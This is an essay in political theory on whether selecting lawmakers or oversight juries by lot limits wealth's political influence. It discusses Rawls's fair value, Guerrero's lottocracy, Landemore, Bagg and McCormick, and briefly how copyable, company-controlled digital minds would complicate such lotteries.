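# Selection by lot as a protection against the political power of wealth, among humans and digital minds

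## What selection by lot is, and how money reaches decisions

Sortition, also called selection by lot, means choosing people for a public task by random draw. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many courts still use it to find jurors. Some political theorists want to draw lawmakers by lot as well. One of their main reasons is that a rich person can pay for an election campaign but can't buy a win in a fair lottery. Does choosing by lot therefore keep wealth out of politics? And would it still do so if some of the members chosen were digital minds, which run on computers and which a firm might own and copy?

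### From the jury to the lottocracy

The trial jury is the kind of sortition most people know. A court draws names from a list of residents, summons those people, excuses some and seats a dozen or so of the rest. The jurors hear evidence from both sides, discuss it in private, reach a verdict and go home. Nobody knows who will decide the case until the court seats the jurors, so nobody can bribe them before then.

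Political scientists use the word "minipublic" for any group chosen by lottery to deliberate, from a jury upwards. Chwalisz (2019) reports that many scholars define minipublics by their careful, open discussion of the evidence and by a membership that random selection has made representative. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic of roughly 50 to 200 people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

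Jury service is usually a legal duty, but people can decline to join an assembly. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes a two-stage procedure for recruiting them. A public authority first invites a very large number of randomly chosen people. A second draw, among those who volunteer, then produces a group that broadly matches the public. Organisers often achieve this match with quotas, which require the group to include a set number of, say, women or people under thirty. In British Columbia in 2004, the provincial government wrote to 23,034 people about an assembly on electoral reform, and 1,715 volunteered, about one in thirteen. The pool is everyone the organisers draw from, and the panel is the people they draw. Even a fair draw can produce an unrepresentative panel if the pool is unrepresentative.

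Lottocracy, the most ambitious use of selection by lot, abolishes elections and draws lawmakers at random. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), a review of the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's book, describes a version with 20 separate legislatures of 450 members, each handling one subject, such as health care or trade. The political theorist Hélène Landemore also favours government by large minipublics, according to Boston Review's *The Case for Abolishing Elections*.

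These bodies have very different amounts of power. A jury's verdict binds the parties, while a citizens' assembly usually only advises. In the OECD's sequence of steps, the public authority then considers each recommendation and responds with reasons. As an arrangement in between, *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* describes a permanent assembly that can set up a one-off citizens' panel and choose its subject, although the panel can still only recommend. Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, proposes a more powerful body, a temporary citizen oversight jury that judges whether private interests have captured a particular official decision, meaning turned it to their own advantage. If the jurors found capture, the decision would be overturned or sent for further review.

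When an assembly only advises, a company that dislikes its advice can ignore the members and try to influence the minister who has to answer them. If the members have the last word, the company has reason to try to influence them instead. Giving a minipublic real power may therefore protect its decisions from pressure on ministers while exposing its members to pressure directly.

### How much influence should wealth have?

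Anyone who says the rich have too much political influence needs some idea of how much would be acceptable. The best-known standard comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice has two principles. The first guarantees every citizen the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequality only if there is fair equality of opportunity and if differences in income and wealth leave the worst-off better off than they would otherwise be. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle.

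Radical democrats and socialists objected that equal liberties on paper mean little if people with more wealth and responsibility can steer legislation their way. In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls answered by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. The liberty is a legal entitlement that is the same for everyone, while its worth is how useful it is to the person who holds it, which depends on things like money and education. Free speech, for example, is worth more to someone who owns a newspaper. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, because the difference principle already gives the worst-off more means to use their liberties than any other distribution would.

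He made an exception only for the political liberties, which must have what he called their fair value. Their worth must be approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal, for all citizens, rich or poor. Each citizen should have a fair chance of holding office and of affecting what the government decides.

Rawls singles out politics mainly because the political process has limited space. A legislature has only so many seats and so much time, so people with greater means can combine to push out those with less. Religion is different, because one believer's costly pilgrimage does not get in the way of another's prayers. The political process also produces the laws that shape everyone's economic prospects. Rawls thought that without something close to fair value for the political liberties, a society was unlikely to set up just institutions or to keep them.

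Fair value allows some people to have more influence than others. In a later formulation, quoted by Queralt and González-Ricoy in *The Ballot and the Wallet*, Rawls asked that citizens "similarly gifted and motivated" have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and reaching positions of authority, irrespective of class. A tireless campaigner may therefore have more influence than a neighbour who never goes to a meeting, but should not have more than an equally tireless campaigner who is poorer. The United States seems to fall well short of this. *The Ballot and the Wallet* cites research by the political scientists Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens, who found that senators' votes and federal policy correspond more closely to the preferences of the top fifth of earners than to those of people on middle and low incomes.

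Philosophers agree less about why the standard should bind anyone. Rawls held that fair value was essential for just legislation. Queralt and González-Ricoy doubt this, since people with equal influence can use that influence to take away other people's rights. They argue instead that citizens cannot be fully secure in their sense of their own worth in a society that lets some of them count for less in public decisions. This is a reason to care about unequal influence even when the resulting laws are good.

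Rawls assumed some form of representative democracy and did not suggest lotteries. He advised keeping political parties independent of large concentrations of private wealth and having the public bear much of the cost of politics. In *Ensuring Fair Value*, Scott later argued that lottocracy meets Rawls's standard better than elections do, because a random draw gives every citizen exactly the same chance of office. The standard also covers influence over outcomes, and Scott concedes that the media and advocacy groups could still give some people outsized influence in a lottocracy. He expects the difference from elections in this respect to be one of degree.

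### Equalising wealth, or insulating politics from it

A society that wants fair value can make wealth more equal, so that nobody has enough to buy much influence. Or it can leave wealth unequal and try to stop it from turning into political influence, for instance by capping donations and funding parties publicly. Sortition takes the second approach. It doesn't redistribute wealth, but it prevents people from buying their way into the offices filled by lot.

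Queralt and González-Ricoy read Rawls as requiring both approaches. Others put more weight on the size of fortunes, including limitarians, who hold that nobody should have more than some maximum amount of wealth. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* defends this view on the ground that formal constraints on the influence of the wealthy are not sufficient. If that is right, sortition can be at most part of a remedy. Freiman (2012), by contrast, worries in *Equal Political Liberties* that measures to restrict economic inequality may do more to frustrate political equality than to further it. Anyone who shares his worry will want to rely mainly on insulation, and will need to know how well each insulating measure works.

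Even if selection by lot perfectly insulated political decisions from money, it would leave some of the power of wealth in place. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, introducing a volume of essays on private property and political power, distinguish wealth's influence on politics, through campaign finance or lobbying, from power that arises in the supposedly voluntary private sphere. The only large employer in a small town has this second kind of power, and would keep it if the town council were drawn by lot.

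### Five routes of influence

Insulation also has a practical weakness, because people who can no longer spend their money at one point may spend it at another. Wealth can affect who is in the pool, who gets the seat, what rewards or threats members face, what they are told and asked, and what happens to their decision afterwards. A lottery may resist money better at some of these points than at others, so it is not enough to ask whether it resists money in general.

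Selection by lot can draw from a skewed pool even when everyone has the same chance of an invitation, because some people can accept more easily than others. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a critical essay on Guerrero's book, gives an example. Service in Guerrero's legislatures would last three years, and a person living off a trust fund could accept more easily than one who looks after an ill grandparent or runs a small business alone. This holds even though Guerrero would pay members well.

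Money also affects who wins elections. Wealthy candidates can pay for advertisements that make their names familiar. Zakaras's *Lot and Democratic Representation* cites the political theorist Bernard Manin, who observes that elections reward people who draw attention to themselves and that wealth attracts attention. It also cites John McCormick, another political theorist, who adds that the wealthy find it easier to build a reputation and acquire skills such as public speaking. The median member of the US Congress has more than twelve times the net worth of the median household, according to Boston Review. Of the ways money influences decisions, this is the one a lottery most clearly blocks, provided that nobody rigs the draw.

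Money can also influence decisions through rewards and threats. For example, a legislator may vote the way an industry wants and take a well-paid job there a year after leaving office. A lottery doesn't prevent this, as Boston Review points out, because a member chosen by lot can take the job too. It does give lobbyists less time, because they can't cultivate future members until their names are known. Only evidence can settle whether a citizen who serves once is easier or harder to tempt than a career politician.

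Members who are honest and take no bribes can also go wrong, because they depend on what others tell them and on the question they have to answer. Boston Review raises the possibility that, when a lottocracy sets its agenda, an industry that fears stricter regulation might submit many proposals on other matters so that the members never get to the one on regulation. It adds that the experts who teach the members might themselves be captured.

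Money can influence the outcome after an assembly has finished its work, especially if the assembly only advises. If an assembly recommends a tax on sugary drinks, for example, the manufacturers can still lobby the finance minister, pay for a publicity campaign against the tax, or keep it in the courts for years.

A random draw protects against the influence of money only when seats are filled. Any further protection depends on other rules, such as how much members earn, which jobs they may take later, and who picks the witnesses. The routes by which money reaches decisions also affect one another, since a lobby with no candidates to fund can spend more on experts and publicity.

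### What changes with digital minds

So far the members have been humans, whom nobody owns or can copy. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and might have interests or rights of its own. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) count only computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the idea likely or important. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) leaves open whether digital minds are conscious and defines them by observable traits, including consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. He describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now, and whether any existing AI system is one is disputed.

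Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily, as long as there is hardware to run it on. In a lottery among humans, a billionaire has one entry, like everyone else. But if every digital mind also had an entry, a billionaire could add entries by paying for copies.

The other is control. A digital mind may have a controller, a person or firm that runs it and can alter, copy or stop it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that all this could happen invisibly, inside a single computer. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed widely expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, so the controllers would often be businesses. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) presents a thought experiment about Emma, an AI system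 with a cognitive makeup much like an adult human's. To avoid angering any of its users, the company that made her, OpenMind, does not allow her to develop or express political views. Suppose that Emma is selected by lot for a panel that will decide how to regulate OpenMind. The company would not need to bribe her, because it could alter her before the vote.

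## The argument for replacing elections with lotteries

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, has made the most detailed case for abolishing elections, first in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and then at greater length in his 2024 book *Lottocracy*. In a 2018 interview with Rutgers Today, *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he predicted that a government without campaigns, political advertising and re-election would escape the control of wealthy corporations. This is a much stronger claim than that nobody can buy a win in a lottery, so he has to show that companies that can no longer pay for campaigns won't find another way to get the laws they want.

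### From ignorant voters to captured officials

Guerrero judges a political system by how well it solves a society's problems, such as keeping people safe and treating them fairly. Elections should help, because voters can remove a representative who serves them badly. But in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero argues that the threat of removal works only if voters know what their representative has done and can judge whether it was good.

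Suppose a congressman votes to loosen the limit on lead in drinking water. A voter in his district might never hear about the vote. If she does, she might know nothing about lead limits. Even if she understands the subject, she might be unable to tell whether the change will be good for the country or for her own family. Any of these gaps stops her from holding him to account. Guerrero doesn't think she is being lazy, because one vote almost never decides an election. She therefore has little reason to study water policy, and her congressman also votes on many other subjects.

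Guerrero thinks that when voters are uninformed, elections work badly whether or not representatives follow their wishes. If representatives do what voters want, they base laws on misinformation and guesswork. If they use their own judgement, nobody can check them, and companies with a lot at stake can win them over. He finds this kind of capture more plausible. In an essay quoted on the sortition blog Equality by Lot (*Alexander Guerrero*, 2014), he also argues that the powerful act before election day to ensure that only candidates congenial to them have a realistic chance.

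Officials can be captured without realizing it. A legislator who hears mostly from one industry's experts may sincerely come to believe that what suits the industry is best for everyone. Guerrero suspects this does more damage than knowing corruption because it is harder to notice.

A legislator who is already rich may favor the wealthy without being captured by them. In Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024), the reviewer complained that Guerrero gives too little space to this conflict of interest between rulers and ruled. The reviewer noted that when a manufacturer sells shoddy goods, nobody says its shareholders have captured it. Guerrero replied that he discusses elites throughout the book. He also argues there that a legislature resembling the population will care about different problems from one full of wealthy lawyers. This is a separate argument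 about wealth, and it would hold even if voters were well informed.

### Which steps rest on evidence

Guerrero's argument consists mostly of claims about how people behave, which evidence could support or undermine. The claim with the most support is that voters know little about politics. Guerrero quotes Larry Bartels, who called the ignorance of American voters one of the best-documented features of contemporary politics.

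Ignorance may not prevent voters from holding officials to account, because they can use shortcuts. They can follow a party label, trust a campaign group's endorsement, or vote out the government when their own lives get worse. Guerrero doubts that these work well enough. He cites Bartels and Christopher Achen, who found that voters sometimes punish incumbents for events that had nothing to do with their performance. A party label is also a crude guide to any particular issue, and on some issues voters may find no trustworthy endorsement. These doubts are most convincing for obscure issues. On a prominent issue like the minimum wage, voters can learn which party wants an increase without studying economics.

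Guerrero also has to show that unaccountable officials become captured. He cites Martin Gilens's research on the influence of high earners over American policy, which fits his theory but doesn't show that voters' ignorance causes that influence. Officials might favour the rich because campaigns are expensive, in which case public funding could help without a lottery. Guerrero is pessimistic about such reforms. He told UVA Law (2023) that he became interested in lotteries at law school, where he talked to people working on campaign finance and came to feel that their proposals would struggle to address the fundamental problems.

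Guerrero acknowledges that nobody can yet test directly whether a lottocracy would suffer less capture than an elected government, because no country has tried one on this scale. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, the political scientists Landa and Pevnick (2020) conclude that any comparison has to rest mainly on theory, particularly about the incentives each system creates.

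The comparison also depends on the type of election. Boston Review suggests judging lottocracy against proportional representation, in which people vote for parties and each party wins seats in proportion to its votes. Such systems usually have more than two parties, focus more on policy and elect legislatures that look more like the public. Guerrero answers that their voters are still ignorant. If so, his case doesn't depend on the peculiarities of American politics, but it relies more on the claim that ignorant voters cannot hold even a party to account.

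### Twenty legislatures chosen by lot

Guerrero's plan for single-subject legislatures, such as one for water, has changed over time. In his article on them, he imagined 30 legislatures of 300 people each and suggested paying members around $500,000 a year. In his 2024 book, there would be 20 legislatures of 450, or 9,000 members in all. Members would serve three-year terms, and each legislature would replace 150 of them every year, so the country would need 3,000 new legislators annually.

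Guerrero would make service voluntary and encourage it with pay, because he thinks a state can force people to turn up but can't easily force them to do their best. Members would receive at least about $100,000 a year, and anyone who normally earns more than that would get 1.1 times their usual income. Someone who earns $40,000 would gain at least about $60,000 a year, and someone who earns $300,000 would gain $30,000.

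Members who deal with a single subject have time to learn it. Guerrero notes that elected legislatures could specialise too, if each citizen voted for only three of the thirty. That would also reduce how much voters need to know. But an energy company might then find out who the energy voters were and aim its advertising at them, which it couldn't do under a lottery because there would be no voters.

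Suppose the water legislature is starting a new session. Advocacy and citizens' groups propose laws, and the 300 members in their second or third year choose which to take up. A poll of citizens who have followed five day-long discussions of the final five proposals helps guide their choice. In the learning phase, members hear from experts, perhaps drawn at random from a database of people with suitable credentials. They also hear from advocates, who might earn a slot by collecting enough signatures or endorsements. Members then deliberate, draft a law and vote on it. In the version with thirty legislatures, they also hold public meetings in their home areas, and staff experienced in drafting laws help with the wording.

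Other bodies chosen by lot, which Guerrero calls structural assemblies, set the rules of debate, allocate money among the legislatures and regulate how people get to speak in the learning phase. Guerrero would also abolish the elected presidency, because he thinks presidential elections dominate and distort the political agenda. He would introduce these changes gradually, starting with towns, counties and perhaps states to see what works.

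### Landemore's case for citizen rule

Hélène Landemore also wants citizens chosen by lot to govern. Guerrero's argument starts from voters' inability to monitor their representatives, while hers starts from the ideal that everyone should share power equally and the belief that ordinary people can reason well together. Her 2020 book *Open Democracy* criticises both direct democracy and elections, and proposes large minipublics instead. In a remark reproduced in the online text collection *Democracy*, she says people are noticing the limits of choosing rulers without being able to choose outcomes.

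Landemore discussed her latest book with Chwalisz in an interview that shares its title, *Politics Without Politicians*. She said that she had resisted the book's conclusion for a decade or more. She now believes that the founders of modern democracies invented a form of oligarchy to which the public consents. It gives disproportionate power to the wealthy, but also to people with education, connections and a psychological inclination to rule. Money is therefore only part of her objection. In *what if we fired all the politicians*, a recorded Wisdom of Crowds debate, she argues that electoral politics favours the loud, the ambitious and the power-hungry. Cheaper campaigns would not change that. She proposes constantly reshuffling the people in charge so that nobody accumulates power.

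Guerrero and Landemore disagree about volunteers. Landemore's *Open Democracy* accepts them as another kind of democratic representative, provided that anyone may volunteer. Guerrero objects, in a line quoted by Boston Review, that self-selection produces "dramatic skew along every demographic dimension we are likely to care about". Boston Review applies the same objection to Guerrero's own legislators, since they are free to decline. The objection also applies to his agenda-setting phase, because the people who can spend a week following discussions of water policy have selected themselves, as have the groups that collect signatures in order to speak.

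They also differ over who should run an assembly. Guerrero specifies phases and procedures in advance, although his structural assemblies could revise them. Landemore wants the members to take charge as soon as possible. She told Chwalisz about a citizens' assembly on property taxes in Connecticut, where she was one of seventeen people on the governance committee. The committee planned to give up all its votes on July 11 and let the assembly members decide which experts to hear and how to spend their time.

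Landemore had come to doubt committees like this while serving on one for a French assembly on the end of life. A former member of that assembly later wrote that participants had so little control over the agenda and the experts that they never learned to govern themselves. When they could choose who would write the final report, they chose the facilitators because they didn't trust one another. Facilitators and organisers with this much influence are an obvious target for anyone who wants to sway an assembly. But members who choose their own experts may know little about the subject at that point, and may have heard of only one expert, who has been well publicised.

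Landemore's main warning about money is that purely advisory assemblies are weak, prone to capture and useful to governments that want to look as if they are listening. She cites Michigan as evidence that citizens can make binding decisions. A commission of 13 ordinary voters drew the state's new electoral maps in 2021. She also sees the French climate convention as effectively a group of legislators.

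### Rewards after leaving office

Landa and Pevnick draw the opposite lesson from today's assemblies. They think members deliberate well partly because so little depends on what they decide, and that lobbyists will arrive once the decisions matter. They grant that legislators chosen by lot don't need donors, but argue that such legislators might be easier to buy than politicians.

Their reason is that politicians usually want to keep their jobs. A senator who sells out too openly may lose the next election, whereas people chosen by lot will leave office however well they behave. A trade group could build a reputation for giving former legislators lucrative jobs, and current members would understand what was on offer without an explicit deal. Most people would also get only one chance to serve, which may increase the temptation to profit from it.

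Whether this is right depends on whether voters notice what a senator does, because fear of losing office restrains her only if they do. Guerrero and defenders of elections disagree on the same question. Landa and Pevnick themselves say that one vote every few years is often too coarse a tool to control a representative who decides on many subjects. The need to win re-election probably gives real protection on a question that everybody follows, such as a large cut in pensions. It probably gives very little on a change in how a regulator measures a pollutant, so a lottery would sacrifice less on questions like that.

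In response to concerns about bribery and jobs, Guerrero argues that rotation makes allies expensive. A company that wanted a majority of the water legislature would need 226 members on its side, and a third of the legislature would leave every year. In Congress, the company might cultivate one committee chair for decades. In his article on single-issue legislatures, Guerrero also proposes that members lose their salary if they have forbidden contact with interested parties or accept benefits from them before or after their service, and that members agree to let the state monitor them.

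One objection, raised in Boston Review, is that the same safeguards could protect elected officials too. This seems right about jobs after office, since even without a lottery, a parliament could ban its former members from working for the industries they regulated. Campaign money is different because elected politicians have to raise it. The law must therefore allow some payments from people with an interest in their votes, and investigators must work out which ones are corrupt. Someone chosen by lot has no campaign, so the law could forbid all such payments. Guerrero also says that members who don't raise money should be easier to monitor.

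Former legislators may be hard to monitor in practice because 3,000 people would leave office every year, giving the state about 30,000 to watch after a decade. Many would also need to go back to work. A refinery worker who had served on the energy legislature might have no job to return to except the one the rules forbade.

Heavy penalties for misconduct could also make a lottocracy less representative. Landa and Pevnick point out that many historical systems that used lotteries punished officials severely. If a modern lottocracy did the same, cautious people might refuse to serve, and those who accepted could differ from the public in ways that quotas for age or sex wouldn't correct. Compulsory service would prevent this, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much, and Guerrero also rejects it. A voluntary lottocracy therefore has to balance deterring bribery against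 keeping its members representative.

### Who persuades, who proposes and who teaches

Companies could also try to influence future members before the lottery picks them. Landa and Pevnick expect energy companies in a lottocracy to spend money on shaping what the public thinks about climate change, because any citizen might end up writing the law. Guerrero had argued in 2014 that advertising can make a candidate seem likeable enough to win an election, but can't teach a randomly chosen citizen how to vote on the details of a bill. Landa and Pevnick reply that advertisers can instead promote a broad ideology, recruit people to it and then lobby the supporters whom the lottery happens to pick.

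Guerrero is probably right that such spending would become less efficient. A donor in an election can concentrate on a few close races, but an advertiser in a lottocracy has to persuade a whole country to reach a handful of future legislators, who will then spend months hearing from other people. Those people would be a more attractive target for influence than the general public.

Guerrero defends the learning phase by arguing that an industry can't choose which experts appear. If the legislature draws them at random from a pool that their profession has accredited, the industry would have to buy an entire academic field. Experts would also declare who funds them, and they would have no vote. This works well when few experts in a field depend on the industry. If one in ten does and the legislature draws five from a large pool, the chance that most of the five are dependent is under 1%. If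 six in ten do, the chance rises to about 68%. Disclosure would warn the members about this dependence, but it wouldn't supply independent research that nobody had funded.

Setting the agenda is a greater weakness. Boston Review concludes that it would mostly be special interests that had the time, money and organisation to prepare a proposal for the water legislature, or even knew that it existed. The members can reject bad proposals, but it is harder for them to notice a good one that nobody has made. The poll that guides them offers little protection, since a company could pay its supporters to take the week off.

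Guerrero answers partly by comparing the proposal with Congress, which already does much of its work in specialised committees, where most bills die and few voters are watching. Members have considerable influence over their committee assignments, so representatives of farming states gather on the agriculture committee. A pure lottery would end this, because farmers would have no better chance than anyone else of joining the agriculture legislature. One variant Guerrero considers would lose that advantage, because it lets citizens name the issues that interest them most and enter the draw only for those.

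He also expects attempts at capture to be easier to spot when each subject has its own legislature and public debates. This may be too optimistic, because the same journalists and campaigners would have to follow twenty legislatures. Boston Review raises the concern that only the powerful would be watching.

Guerrero could draw a better reply from his earlier article on single-issue legislatures, where he suggests using deliberative polls to help set the agenda. Organisers of such a poll give a random sample of people balanced information and time for discussion, and then ask for their views. A company couldn't fill the sample with its supporters, so the objection is more damaging to an open, week-long consultation than to lotteries as such. But somebody would still have to choose the questions and write the briefing materials, and that person would be worth lobbying.

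Boston Review also predicts that something like political parties would return. A citizen who cares about schools, hospitals and clean water can't follow twenty legislatures at once, so she would want to support an organisation that shares her priorities, writes proposals and sends people to the meetings. According to Boston Review, Guerrero claims that parties would matter far less without elections and might eventually disappear. Yet he includes working within parties and giving money to political causes among the ways citizens could still participate, and his article mentions party organisation as one possible source of agenda items.

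So he seems to accept that parties would survive in some form, and wealthy donors could fund them. These parties would have less power over legislators than existing ones, because they couldn't offer or refuse anyone a seat. They might also help large groups of people with little money. Greene fears that a lottocracy would give mass movements no obvious outlet, even though the interests of people with and without property conflict. The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati similarly stress that voters shape policy when they choose between parties. If lottocrats try to keep organised parties out, they may weaken wealthy interests less than the opponents of those interests, because wealthy interests can hire lobbyists and researchers.

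### From the vote to the result

When an assembly is only advisory, the side that loses there can still lobby the government. Guerrero's proposal mostly prevents this by letting legislatures chosen by lot enact laws themselves. But officials would have to carry out those laws, and they would usually have been in their jobs for much longer than the legislators. Landa and Pevnick argue that inexperienced members would depend on civil servants or lobbying firms for information. Officials who disliked a policy could also delay it until its supporters had left the legislature.

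Longer terms would help members stand up to officials, but would give lobbyists more time to get to know the members. In the discussion at Equality by Lot, the commenter Simon Threlkeld said that even three years was too long. He argued that members earning $100,000 would be richer than most of the public and would spend their time among well-paid colleagues, experts and lobbyists. He prefers juries of about 1,000 people who hear the case for and against one proposed law, vote by secret ballot and go home. This would give lobbyists less time, but somebody else would have to draft the laws. Bagg goes further and would take lawmaking away from citizens chosen by lot.

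Guerrero admits that he has no complete solution to the problem of the bureaucracy. He told UVA Law that special interests might capture it immediately, while ordinary members failed to understand its reports. He called this an open question for every political system and argued that elected politicians do no better, since they are often captured themselves and then shape the bureaucracy to suit their backers. A lottocratic legislature could at least appoint the head of an environmental agency openly and on the basis of relevant experience. An elected legislature could do the same, but its members might have donors who preferred another candidate.

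The local trials that Guerrero recommends could show whether ordinary people can question experts and supervise officials, but they would be a poor test of whether lotteries limit the influence of money. By Landa and Pevnick's reasoning, a town panel might stay free of corruption only because no company cared enough about its decisions to try to influence them.

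## The argument for juries that check officials and the rich

Guerrero and Landemore want citizens chosen by lot to make the laws. More cautious theorists would leave lawmaking to elected politicians and ask randomly chosen citizens to check what politicians, officials and rich people do. These citizens would have less power, but wealthy interests might also have fewer ways to influence them.

### Keeping out bad reasons

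Bagg starts from the political theorist Peter Stone's general account of when to draw lots. Anyone who can choose an official for a good reason can also choose one for a bad reason. A minister appointing a bank regulator might pick the candidate who understands banking best or the one the banks prefer, and could defend either choice by citing the candidate's experience. A lottery excludes all reasons, good and bad, so it favours neither the expert nor the banks' preferred candidate. Stone concludes that a lottery is worth using when the benefit of excluding bad reasons outweighs the harm of excluding good ones.

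A lottery makes more sense when most people could do the job and somebody powerful would like to decide who does it. By this test, nobody should choose surgeons by lot, because most people can't perform surgery.

Bagg argues that random selection protects officials from influence in three ways. First, money can't influence who gets the job, either through a campaign or through lobbying the minister who makes the appointment. A company could still try to rig the draw, but Bagg thinks lotteries are so simple and open that cheating is unusually difficult.

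Random selection also removes the pressures of a political career, such as the hope of earning a promotion or a job in industry by doing favours for influential people. Bagg says that people chosen by lot don't face these incentives, so a company would have to influence them with cash bribes or threats of violence, which are easier to police. Landa and Pevnick would reject this claim for legislators chosen by lot, because a trade group could reward them with jobs after their term. The claim is more convincing for a juror who serves for two weeks and whose name the company never learns.

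The third protection is against the shared outlook of people who work in politics. Many of them come from privileged backgrounds, and even a diverse group of politicians would share habits such as deference to experts. They know more about politics than most people, but their opinions are more central to their identity, so Bagg thinks new information is less likely to change their minds. Someone with little interest in politics may notice what they have all missed. This seems the weakest of Bagg's three claims, because outsiders have blind spots too.

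None of these protections requires the members to resemble the public, so a jury of twelve can be hard to corrupt even though it is too small to represent a country. Bagg points out that an accurate sample of a large and varied population typically needs thousands of people, too many for a proper discussion.

### Why Bagg would keep them away from lawmaking

A legislature chosen by lot would have the same three protections, but Bagg opposes it because of what would happen after the draw. Lawmaking has no fixed subject, and decisions in one area affect many others. Money spent on hospitals can't go to schools, for instance, and a law on clean rivers changes what farmers can grow. Bagg thinks even the most gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers.

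Somebody would have to provide that training. Drawing on the philosopher Lachlan Umbers, Bagg expects the facilitators of such a legislature to become extremely powerful and to attract extraordinary efforts to capture them.

Changing the length of members' terms wouldn't solve the problem. Bagg, following Landa and Pevnick, argues that members who served for years would probably form factions and trade favours, much as elected politicians do. Members who served for only a few months would depend even more on how the facilitators presented each issue. Arlen (2021), in *Citizen Tax Juries*, sums up Landa and Pevnick's view as a dilemma in which a body chosen by lot is either strong but open to capture or protected but weak. Landa and Pevnick do accept that such bodies could usefully gather information and suggest topics alongside an elected legislature.

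Guerrero's single-subject legislatures would reduce how much each member has to learn. Bagg replies that somebody would still have to divide up the subjects and decide which goals matter most when money is short, and that facilitators would end up doing this out of public view. Guerrero gives part of this job to his structural assemblies, but their members would face the broadest questions, so on Bagg's reasoning they would need the most training.

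Bagg is less critical of systems that pair an elected chamber with one chosen by lot, because political parties would then fight over the agenda in public. He expects the randomly chosen members to follow the parties' lead, which he considers better than following facilitators. But they would still have to judge whether each law was wise, which would require knowing how it fitted with many other laws.

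The citizen oversight jury has a much narrower task, which is to examine a single official decision for capture. The jurors would take the law as it stands, including its definition of the public interest in that kind of case. Accusations would come from outside groups or anonymous sources in government, so the jury's staff would have little control over the agenda. Advocates for the two sides would provide most of the information. Each might try to mislead the jurors, but the jurors would know which side the advocate was on and an opponent could reply, whereas nobody may notice when a supposedly neutral facilitator leaves something out.

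In his summary of the article, Bagg warns that involving more of the public doesn't by itself keep money out of politics. He notes that technology companies in California spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a ballot initiative that denied benefits to millions of their workers, and that voters passed it.

### How a jury would review a defence contract

Bagg suggests that oversight juries could review defence contracts. A jury might, for example, review a ministry's agreement to pay a shipbuilder $2 billion for patrol boats that a rival had offered to build for $1.7 billion.

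The law could send every contract above a certain value to a jury, or only those that an outside group appeals. Automatic review seems safer, because otherwise the shipbuilder might offer its rival some of the work in exchange for not appealing.

A court would then draw jurors from the whole population. Bagg would make service compulsory, so the jury wouldn't be limited to people with the time or desire to volunteer. This is easier to justify than compulsory service in a legislature, because each case would last a few weeks at most. To protect the jurors from bribes and threats, the court could keep their names secret, restrict press coverage and monitor them after the trial, as courts already do in some criminal cases.

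One advocate would argue that the shipbuilder had captured the ministry, and another would defend the contract. The shipbuilder could probably afford better lawyers than a small campaign group could. Bagg mentions repaying the costs of challengers who win, but a group with little money would still risk losing and not being repaid. Public funding for the challenger from the start would do more to even up the contest.

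For defence contracts, Bagg suggests that the challenger might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company actively manipulated the officials. The law might also define the public interest narrowly, as getting a given service at the lowest cost. Here the challenger could point to the extra $300 million and to emails in which the shipbuilder offered the head of procurement a job. The jurors wouldn't need to know whether the country should have patrol boats.

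If the challenger convinced the jurors, they could cancel the contract. In a weaker version, they could only send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review, which would give the shipbuilder a new group of people to lobby. Bagg thinks the main benefit would be deterrence, because officials who expected a jury to examine their decisions would be less likely to do favours.

A test this strict would miss many cases of capture. Perhaps the shipbuilder never offered anyone a job, but the head of procurement knew that the last three people in her post all went to work there. She might favour the company without any manipulation that a challenger could prove. Or the company might have persuaded the ministry years earlier to ask for a type of hull that only the company makes. Its bid would then be the cheapest for that boat, and the jury would approve the contract.

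A looser test would let juries recognise more kinds of capture. Bagg suggests that in reviews of large company mergers, challengers might only have to show harm to the public interest, which the law could define broadly enough to include dangerous concentrations of power. But jurors would then have to weigh prices, jobs and competition, and they would need more teaching. Broadening the test also makes the jury's work more like lawmaking, which Bagg wants to keep away from juries.

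His partial answer is that people can often tell that a decision is against the public interest without knowing which decision would be best. Economists may disagree about how a government should auction radio frequencies, but they can agree that the winning company shouldn't bribe the auctioneer. This answer works well for bribery but helps less with the hull, since the jurors would have to know something about ships to see that anything was wrong.

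Bagg worries most that another body with the power to block decisions could obstruct reform. For example, a chemical company might accuse a regulator of favouring a rival, just to delay a new limit on pollution. Bagg recommends starting cautiously and regards the juries as an addition to judges and expert panels.

### Tribunes who can't be rich

In the Roman Republic, the common citizens, or plebeians, had their own officials, called tribunes, who protected them from the upper class. The political theorist John McCormick, inspired by Machiavelli's writings on Rome and Florence, wants to revive this office in the United States. He outlined his plan in *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006) and developed it in his 2011 book *Machiavellian Democracy*.

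According to a review on Equality by Lot, *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) proposes an annual lottery to choose 51 tribunes from the whole population except the wealthiest 10% of households. Each year, the tribunes could block one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision by majority vote. They could also call one national referendum, whose result would have the force of federal law, and start impeachment proceedings against one official from each branch of government.

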